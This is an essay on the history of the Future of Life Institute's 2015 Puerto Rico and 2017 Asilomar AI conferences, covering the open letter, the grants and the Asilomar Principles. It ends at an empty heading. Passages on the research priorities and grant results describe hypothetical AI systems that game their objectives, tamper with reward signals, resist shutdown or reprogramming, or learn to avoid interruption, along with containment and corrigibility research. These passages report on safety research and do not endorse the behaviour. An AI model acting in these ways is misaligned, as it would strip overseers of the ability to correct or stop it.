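# The Future of Life Institute's AI conferences in Puerto Rico (2015) and Asilomar (2017), and how they helped make AI safety respectable

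## Why was the Puerto Rico conference held, and what happened there?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2015 it gathered about 80 AI researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss where AI was heading. That meeting led to an open letter on research priorities and a grants programme. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The two meetings have a reputation for making AI safety respectable among AI researchers, many of whom had thought of it as science fiction.

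AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. Much of it concerns alignment, or making a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Some people in the field worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They regard it as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

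### A tiny field that researchers avoided

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the earliest groups in the field, estimated in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. His estimate leaves out people who wrote about AI risk as philosophers or forecasters, but budgets were small too. MIRI took in about $1.24 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, spent about $1 million a year on all its subjects together. GiveWell, a charity evaluator looking for neglected causes to fund, reported both figures in its overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

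GiveWell's staff already knew the arguments for worrying about AI, but they didn't understand why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with those arguments so little.

The history of AI partly explains why the conference was held. The field's founders set out in the 1950s to build a machine that could think, failed, and lost much of their funding and credibility in slumps that researchers call "AI winters". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes how the remaining researchers retreated to narrower problems such as vision and speech, and how the consequences of full success came to seem distant, even silly. Outsiders took up the question of what those consequences would be. In the 1990s many of them met on an online discussion list run by the Extropians, a libertarian wing of the transhumanist movement, whose members also hoped to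 abolish death and settle the universe. Bostrom was active there, as was the main founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

A computer science professor who spoke up about superintelligence therefore risked being taken for one of this crowd. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" types.

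Researchers also had better reasons for skepticism. The systems they worked with every day could barely guide a robot to open a door. The most alarming scenario was the "intelligence explosion", described by the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, in which a machine good enough at design builds a better machine, which builds a better one still, until human intelligence is left far behind. No programmer had ever written code that could substantially improve itself, and nobody knew whether such a process would keep accelerating or stall. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

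### The profession's first look, in 2009

Etzioni and Ng had both taken part in the one serious attempt by AI researchers to examine the question themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading professional society, set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all of them senior researchers. They split into three groups, on long-term concerns, on shorter-term problems, and on ethics and law. They conferred by email and phone for some months and met at Asilomar in February 2009.

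The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They noted that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, after a sudden advance, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

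The panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The long-term group even suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and refocusing on nearer-term problems such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability. Yet the same group saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems to minimise unexpected outcomes, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion". David McAllester, who headed the group, told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent certainty of fifty safe years "feels like hubris to me", but Selman remembered the prevailing mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

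So in 2009 the profession's official view was closer to reassurance than to concern. But Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) set out the plan for a long-running study at Stanford that grew directly from the panel, and the study's topics included the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems.

### What changed in 2014

Five years after the panel, Selman had noticed a shift among a good fraction of AI researchers. In his talk at the Puerto Rico conference, *Intelligence Explosion*, he attributed it mainly to technical progress. After more than fifty years, machine perception was starting to work. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search that relied on a description of the machine's surroundings, which nothing could yet supply. Now deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was letting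 systems see and hear, which gave the older methods the descriptions they needed. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, so the advance surprised the field. It also brought in companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu, on a scale that Selman thought unprecedented in AI.

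The other change was the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, which became a bestseller. Its central argument, as GiveWell summarised it, has three steps. First, AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, which could leave the first such system more powerful than anyone able to oppose it. Second, a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily have humane goals. It could in principle have the sole goal of calculating more digits of pi, and would be technically easier to build than a machine that valued human welfare. Third, almost any open-ended goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. For example, a factory system told to make as many paperclips as possible might convert the Earth into paperclips, even if it had no malice and understood its instructions.

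Each step is open to challenge. GiveWell's researchers doubted that advanced AI had to be an agent pursuing goals, since narrower tools might transform the world first. They also pointed out that chess programs took decades to go from strong club level to surpassing the world champion, which counts against a sudden leap. Still, they found the published objections largely unconvincing. They thought many critics had attacked a scenario of conscious, resentful machines that Bostrom had not described.

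Famous people carried the argument to a much wider public. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published a warning with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted by the University of Georgia, 2015). Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he went further, as Fortune reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

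None of this made it easier for working researchers to take up the subject. As Khatchadourian observed, the dispute took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and each side mostly saw caricatures of the other. Anyone who wanted AI researchers to discuss the risk seriously had to get them away from the media attention.

### Who organised the meeting, and who paid

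FLI was an unlikely host. It was run by volunteers and had launched only in May 2014, with a public discussion at MIT moderated by the actor Alan Alda. The topics ranged from synthetic biology and personal genetics to autonomous weapons, according to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014). None of FLI's five founders was an established AI researcher: Tegmark was a professor at MIT, Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist, Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, Meia Chita-Tegmark did research in developmental psychology, and Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype.

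Tallinn's money mattered most. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, named Tallinn as the conference's funder. FLI also credited its own funds and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University group that Tallinn had co-founded and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directed. Tallinn was already giving money to MIRI and FHI, so the sceptics would be attending a conference funded by someone who had made up his mind about AI risk.

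The organisers made up for this with their choice of committee. The main record of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's web page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gives the programme, the house rules and the names of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee. They included Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who together wrote the standard AI textbook, were also members, as was Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international meeting. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, were on the committee too. The other members were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and Tegmark.

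Nobody from MIRI, FHI or CSER sat on the committee, so the invitation came from researchers' own senior colleagues rather than from someone in the other camp, such as Bostrom or MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some of the committee may have given little more than their names, since neither Horvitz nor Norvig appears in the participant list or the group photograph, but the names themselves did much to make the invitation persuasive.

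### The people in the room

The Future of Life Institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 short biographies. At least thirteen, or about one in six, are of staff or founders of MIRI, FHI and CSER, groups that already worked on existential risk. At least eleven participants came from Google and DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. They included research scientists, policy staff and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker.

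The university researchers included some of the most senior people in the field. Among them were Russell, Rossi and Selman; Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Tom Mitchell, who founded the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon; and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the main textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Five members of the 2009 panel attended, including Selman. Economists, lawyers, ethicists and investors made up much of the rest. Howie Lempel came from GiveWell, whose staff had paused their own inquiry into AI risk when they heard about the conference.

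The list does not include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, or Ng and Etzioni, the two sceptics from the old panel. The gathering was broad, but it was not a random sample of AI researchers, and the loudest critics stayed away or were not invited.

Several of the less prominent guests later became influential in AI. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. Fortune (2015) reported that Musk was also a backer. Paul Christiano, listed as a doctoral student in theoretical computer science who blogged about AI and philanthropy, went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Hassabis and Legg stayed at DeepMind and built it into one of the leading AI laboratories. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, then graduate students, became well-known safety researchers. The conference gave people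 like these a few days with the field's senior figures in a setting where AI risk was an accepted topic, which was rare in 2015.

### Three days in San Juan

FLI admitted no press and kept the meeting quiet until it was over. It also announced Chatham House rules, which usually let people repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. FLI's version was stricter: participants could not share anyone's talk or remarks without that person's permission. Researchers could therefore admit to a worry or a change of mind without risking sensational press coverage. As a result, no full record of the discussions exists. Most speakers later released their slides, but the arguments on the panels and on the beach survive only in the recollections of people who were there, and most of those who wrote about the meeting were pleased with how it had gone.

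The guests arrived on the evening of Friday 2 January. Saturday opened with four overview talks, by Ryan Calo on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. The audience laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the common belief that only luddites who know little about AI worry about its risks. The later sessions ran for three hours each, usually with a few twenty-minute talks and then a panel. Formal sessions took up fifteen hours in total. On both full days the organisers also left more than two hours after lunch, four and a half hours in all, for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach, and the groups then had fifteen minutes to report back.

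Serious researchers could discuss two of the four themes without embarrassment. The economics session, on Saturday afternoon, dealt with how to gain from AI without wrecking the labour market. The last session, on Monday morning, covered law and ethics, from military systems to liability for accidents. To illustrate the liability problem, the organisers said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved.

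Sunday's sessions covered the more speculative themes. In the morning, Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious spoke about whether and how human-level AI would arrive. The organisers asked people to save questions about ethics and machines' goals for the afternoon, which kept the technical forecasts separate from the debate about danger.

FLI also asked the AI researchers at the conference by what year human-level AI would be at least 50 per cent likely. Their median answer was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more, according to FLI's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI gave neither the number of people who answered nor the exact question, and people who accept an invitation to a conference on the future of AI may well expect more of AI than their colleagues do. Still, the result was close to that of a larger survey by Vincent Müller and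 Bostrom, who put a similar question to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined median of those groups as 2040. Only 31 per cent of the people Müller and Bostrom approached had replied, so their survey also had a selection problem.

The delicate part of the conference was Sunday afternoon's session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Soares had flown in expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The panel included Yudkowsky, who had no academic post and had spent years writing about AI risk online. He sat with Legg of DeepMind, Shanahan of Imperial College London and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Three members of the organising committee shared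 a platform with people whose ideas the profession had kept at a distance. Whether or not they agreed with Bostrom or Yudkowsky, by taking part they treated the question as one that a serious researcher could argue about in front of colleagues.

Selman's talk showed how the two sides might find common ground. He said that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had no consensus on what to do about it. The 1975 model would be hard to apply to AI, because the biologists had faced immediate dangers and could contain their experiments physically, whereas autonomous weapons and driverless cars use the same technology. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal drones, but they could hardly ban face recognition, which already existed. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems themselves, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate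 AI modules that would monitor a running system. He ended by telling the audience that this offered many interesting research opportunities.

A computer scientist could accept that proposal without accepting Bostrom's forecast, because it was for more research of a familiar kind, close to the verification work that the 2009 panel had favoured even while dismissing the larger fear. Conn (2015) recalled in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, that by the end of the conference essentially everyone present had signed an open letter calling for such research, and Musk had promised $10 million to pay for it.

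## What did the 2015 open letter say, and what did the grants pay for?

The Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph open letter from San Juan, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), begins with AI's recent successes. Speech recognition, machine translation and driverless cars had started to work, and even small improvements were now worth enough money to attract more investment. The signatories then make their only request, for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They add that researchers could start on this at once.

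The hopes expressed in those paragraphs include the end of disease and poverty, and the closest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The paragraphs do not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction". They also contain no forecast of when human-level AI might arrive, no call for regulation and no request that anyone slow down. The signatories refer readers to an attached document for specifics but describe it as a set of examples, so signing did not commit anyone to any particular item in it.

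The Register (2015) found the letter's tone considerably more upbeat than Hawking's and Musk's own warnings, and the University of Georgia newsletter called the letter "rather modest". Some reporters still treated it as a warning of doom. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, a writer complained about CNET's and the BBC's coverage and called the letter "not ominous at all".

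FLI released the letter in January 2015, although its page is now dated 28 October 2015. The later date probably comes from the relaunch of FLI's website, which happened that autumn, according to Conn. The same October date appears on Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), a press release that FLI issued on 1 July. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January, when it had just over 70 signatures. AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, printed it in the Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures by press time. FLI's page showed 11,251 signatures in 2026.

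Those totals are a poor guide to opinion among AI researchers, because anyone could sign online. The editor of *AI Magazine* noted that the signatories included filmmakers, artists and students. The names at the top matter more. Russell comes first, followed by the president of AAAI, both chairs of the 2009 panel, the president of IJCAI and DeepMind's three founders. The first fifteen also include LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni, who are not on the Puerto Rico participant list. Bostrom is 45th and Yudkowsky 48th.

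### The document behind the letter

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which was attached to the letter and shares its title, divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. Many of the conference guests had commented on drafts. Daniel Dewey was then a researcher at FHI.

The short-term half starts with questions in economics and law, such as which jobs will be automated first, what governments could do for the people who lose them, and whether a treaty banning autonomous weapons could define "autonomy" precisely enough to be enforceable. It then covers computer science under the headings of verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half applies the same four headings to machines that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks.

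Verification means proving that a system has certain formally stated properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a specification. AI systems are harder to verify because they keep learning and their designers only partly know the surroundings they act in. In the long term, the problem extends to systems that rewrite themselves. Gödel showed that no sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on proofs has no straightforward way to establish that an equally powerful successor will reason correctly.

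Validity is about whether the specification was right ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can mislead if φ is false in the real world or ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof would not have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

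Bostrom's paperclip factory fails in the same way as the vacuum cleaner, but has far more power. In the half of the paper on long-term research, the authors doubt that anyone could write down human values in full, and they expect very capable systems to tamper with their own reward signals. As one remedy, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what a person wants by watching their behavior.

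In its section on security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats hackers as the near-term concern. It cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, as the kind of bug that better-verified systems could avoid. In the long term, the AI system itself might be the attacker, so the paper proposes research on "containers" that would isolate an untrustworthy system from the outside world.

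The last heading, control, covers what to do when everything else has failed ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The problems range from the everyday one of a self-driving car that has to return control to its driver to the long-term one of a machine that resists being switched off or reprogrammed because that would leave its task unfinished. MIRI's researchers had called a system without this tendency "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought work on designing one looked feasible.

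*Research Priorities* discusses superintelligence separately only at the end of this last heading. It introduces the subject by quoting the 2009 AAAI panel, including its "overall skepticism", and Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study. The preceding text already covers much of what worried Bostrom and MIRI, in software engineering terms.

They argued that even a small chance of human-level AI justified the research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They added that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is only partly convincing, because a homeowner knows that the policy will pay out, whereas nobody knew whether safety research done decades early would be of any use. GiveWell raised this problem in 2015, saying that if the largest risks were still far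 off, other people might do the important work later and make the early efforts redundant.

### What did the signatures mean?

The letter's mildness made it easy to sign, but it also makes the signatures hard to interpret. FLI more or less admitted this in May 2015, when it republished *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, which compares sceptics and believers. Members of either camp could sign the letter, because both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. They differed in emphasis, with the sceptics stressing the second point and the believers the first.

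Etzioni signed the letter and later published an article, "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", supported by a survey of AI researchers. "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had not addressed Bostrom's actual argument. Dietterich and Horvitz, the second and third signatories, wrote a separate public letter. In a LessWrong forum thread now headed "Misleading title removed", readers disagreed about whether the two men were playing down superintelligence or just telling the public not to panic.

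The question mattered most to people deciding where to give money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, had sent Lempel and Steinhardt to San Juan. In March 2015 it described the conference as "a major update". It thought the letter had made it fairly clear that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI that researchers could and should prepare for.

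By August GiveWell's staff were more careful, writing that they were uncertain how far the signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. They argued that either answer was a reason for concern. If the signatories did support it, people with relevant expertise were endorsing the worry, and others should take it more seriously. If they did not, they had signed a letter whose attachment listed the problem, with hardly any public comment or disclaimer, which suggested they had not engaged with the question. In that case, the people best placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so, which GiveWell considered itself a reason to err on the side of worrying and to invest in preparation.

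An argument that reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts deserves some suspicion. It works only if researchers could have responded in a way that counted against the risk. They could have done so by refusing to sign and giving good reasons why the danger was not worth preparing for. GiveWell had looked for such reasons, both at the conference and in conversations with senior computer scientists, and had not found any that it thought strong. Most of the support for the argument comes from that search, and the signatures add little.

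GiveWell also overlooked a third kind of signatory. Someone might have thought about superintelligence, judged it remote, and signed because of the material on weapons, privacy and software verification. Few people would publicly disclaim one item in an attachment, so their silence is weak evidence that they hadn't thought about it. Even if they hadn't, this mainly shows that the problem was neglected, not that it was likely to happen. That may be enough for a funder looking for neglected causes, but it is a much weaker reason for anyone else to believe in the danger.

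Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that as late as 2012 he had assumed experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He thought the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, convinced him that the counterarguments did not exist. He gave even more weight to the reception of Bostrom's book, which he had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan. The conference was weaker evidence than he suggests, because Etzioni and Ng, who might have supplied the counterarguments, were not there.

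### Where the money went

Kumar quotes Musk as saying of the letter, when he committed his $10 million, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

FLI set aside $6 million for a first round of grants. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and FLI named 37 winners on 1 July. FLI has variously reported the total awarded as $7.1 million, about $7 million and, in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

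The largest award by far was $1.5 million for an AI policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share under Bostrom. MIRI received about $300,000: $250,000 for alignment work and $49,310 for AI Impacts, its forecasting project. The centre and MIRI together received more than a quarter of the money. Most of the other grants were small and went to university researchers. Half of the 32 research projects received $125,000 or less, often spread over several years. Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, and two other members of the conference's organising committee, Rossi and Selman, also won awards.

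Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Lempel and Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the first-round applications and concluded that good ones would go unfunded. Musk's contribution was fixed at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it in equal parts over three years, so any one-year or two-year project would leave some of it unused. The extra money solved both problems. It also gave the funder a closer look at the new field, since Amodei joined the review panel and Lempel helped redesign the budgets of several projects.

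GiveWell was pleased with the result but complained that the schedule was tight and that some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. FLI had also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. GiveWell suspected that this had helped drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions and was part of the reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners. That gap was unfortunate because progress in deep learning was one of the main reasons for holding the conference.

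### What the grants produced

The grantees presented their work at a two-day workshop in January 2017, just before the Asilomar conference. The programme is in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*. Matching the speakers to the awards in FLI's annual report gives a rough picture of the research the grants funded.

| Workshop session | Speakers' grants | One of the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | $1.1 million | Inferring human values from behaviour (Owain Evans) |
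| Verification, safe self-modification and complexity | $0.8 million | Software that reasons about its own changes (Ramana Kumar) |
| Control and uncertainty | $1.1 million | Noticing unfamiliar situations (Dietterich) |
| Governance and ethics | $2.0 million, mostly for Bostrom's centre | Human control over autonomous weapons (Heather Roff) |

The remaining $1.7 million went to education, forecasting and grantees who did not speak in these sessions.

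Much of this came from the long-term half of the priorities document. Evans and two colleagues worked on a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning. A system that assumes people always act in their own best interests will infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit simply wants to smoke. Their method allows for ignorance and inconsistency in the people the system observes. Christiano used a $50,000 grant to study systems that would do what a human overseer would have told them to do, without the overseer having to step in each time. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA distrusted mathematical proof as a safeguard for self-improving machines. He proposed that these machines make small, reversible changes and keep only those that experience supports.

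The best-known paper came out of Bostrom's grant. In it, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind considered how a machine that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid being interrupted by its operators. They described a way to keep interruptions from affecting what the machine learns, so that it has no incentive to resist them. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the paper, and DeepMind's part in it, with making this kind of concern more mainstream.

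By the end of 2016 FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The best source on the quality of the work is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written about halfway through the longer projects. It isn't independent, since Dewey had helped to run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff reviewed the text. Its verdict was mixed. Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and they might well have done similar work anyway.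 Open Philanthropy stressed that it had not studied the projects in depth.

It had also become more worried that academics were describing their existing research as safety work to win grants. It named no one, but FLI's own list of publications makes the worry easy to understand. In one paper, Aijun Bai and Russell present a more efficient way for AI systems to plan ahead, which makes the systems more capable without obviously making them safer. Some of this is hard to avoid when a funder is trying to win over an established profession, because the researchers whose reputations it wants to benefit from already have their own research programmes.

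The open letter was also part of the reason an official at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, contacted Russell. He persuaded the agency to put language like FLI's into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over government funding than it had thought.

The programme also changed Open Philanthropy's priorities. In early 2015 its top priority among global risks was biosecurity, and it wondered whether Musk's gift had left anything useful to fund in AI. Working on the FLI grants helped to answer that question. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported in September that AI risk had become a higher priority. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, the staff came to believe after the grant that the cause could justify a full-time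 hire, and they gave Dewey a trial. For 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, with Dewey working on it full-time and Karnofsky giving it a significant share of his time.

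## How were the Asilomar Principles made, and what became of them?

FLI's second conference came directly after its grantees' workshop. It opened on the evening of Thursday 5 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and ended at lunchtime on Sunday. Conn lists 156 attendees, twice as many as on the Puerto Rico list, but leaves out Demis Hassabis, who gave a talk. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the investor Alexander Tamas and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre based at MIT. All seven members of the scientific committee had also served on the 2015 committee.

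The guest list had changed more than the committee. Bengio and LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter without going to San Juan, both gave talks. Ng and Etzioni, the sceptics missing from the first meeting, sat on panels. So did Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI since then. Larry Page of Google, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also came.

On Saturday afternoon Tegmark chaired a panel of nine on superintelligence. All nine said it was possible and likely to happen, though Musk first pretended to disagree, according to The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease* (2017). They differed on timing. Musk thought a machine as clever as the cleverest human would overtake all of humanity within days. Big Think also reported author Sam Harris's argument that people who take comfort in AI being 50 or 100 years away assume this is long enough to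 learn how to build it safely.

The Next Web's writer concluded that the only remaining debate was about when machines would become more intelligent than humans. The choice of panellists makes that a poor inference, because seven of the nine had been in San Juan and the organisers had put LeCun, Etzioni and Ng on other panels.

### The precedent of 1975

Geneticists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to discuss another risky technology, recombinant DNA. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts how a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a voluntary halt to the research until scientists understood the hazards better. At Asilomar about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, worked out the conditions for lifting the halt, chiefly physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions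 into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave laboratories a strong reason to comply. The AI researchers who met in 2017 had not halted any research, and no agency planned to make their principles a condition of funding.

### Drafting by survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of the opinions in them, and looked for overlaps that they could distil into principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend the conference and used the replies to revise the list heavily.

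At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording. They improved some principles, added several, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. Other guests' behaviour ranged from rolling their eyes to nearly coming to blows, according to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported, which left 23 principles.

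Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, liked this approach. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already produced principles, and that the field now needed someone to consolidate them. He called FLI's list "something like a meta-analysis".

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. The first five principles are about research. They cover funding for work on beneficial AI, relations with policymakers, and Race Avoidance, under which teams building AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another thirteen are about ethics and values. Several deal with privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons, and under another, Value Alignment, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that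 their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values".

The last five principles, on longer-term issues, went much further than the 2015 letter, whose four paragraphs had avoided the words "risk" and "superintelligence". Two years later, a large majority of a much more prominent group of guests endorsed planning for "catastrophic or existential risks", strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Most of the 23 principles use the word "should". Only three use "must", and two of those are about existential risks and self-improving systems.

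### What a 90 per cent vote measures

If all 156 people on Conn's list voted, sixteen objectors were enough to block a principle. Such a rule favours wording that few people object to. A numerical limit, a deadline or an enforcement body would each have given somebody a reason to vote no, and none of the 23 principles contains one.

Such wording can hide a lot of disagreement. The Capability Caution principle reads, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed, because a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything, but he was bothered that the principle seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a system deciding by itself to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher, supported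 the principle because he thought AI safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

Both men signed the principles, so their signatures, like those on the 2015 letter, do not show that they agreed about the danger.

The voters were also a selected group, like the guests in San Juan, so the 90 per cent figure cannot be generalised to AI researchers as a whole. The result is still striking because the gathering included several well-known sceptics, and especially because the 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public. But FLI reported only the threshold, without vote totals or names, so LeCun, Ng and Etzioni may all have dissented from the longer-term principles.

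The rejected principles would best show where the guests disagreed, but FLI did not name any of them in its account of the process or include the rival versions that lost.

Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, defended the loose wording. Speaking to Gizmodo Australia about the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", he said "we hope people will interpret it in many ways". He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as about making them stronger and faster. That is a reasonable aim for a first attempt at common ground, but the loose wording makes it hard to judge anyone's conduct by the principles later.

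### The case against the principles

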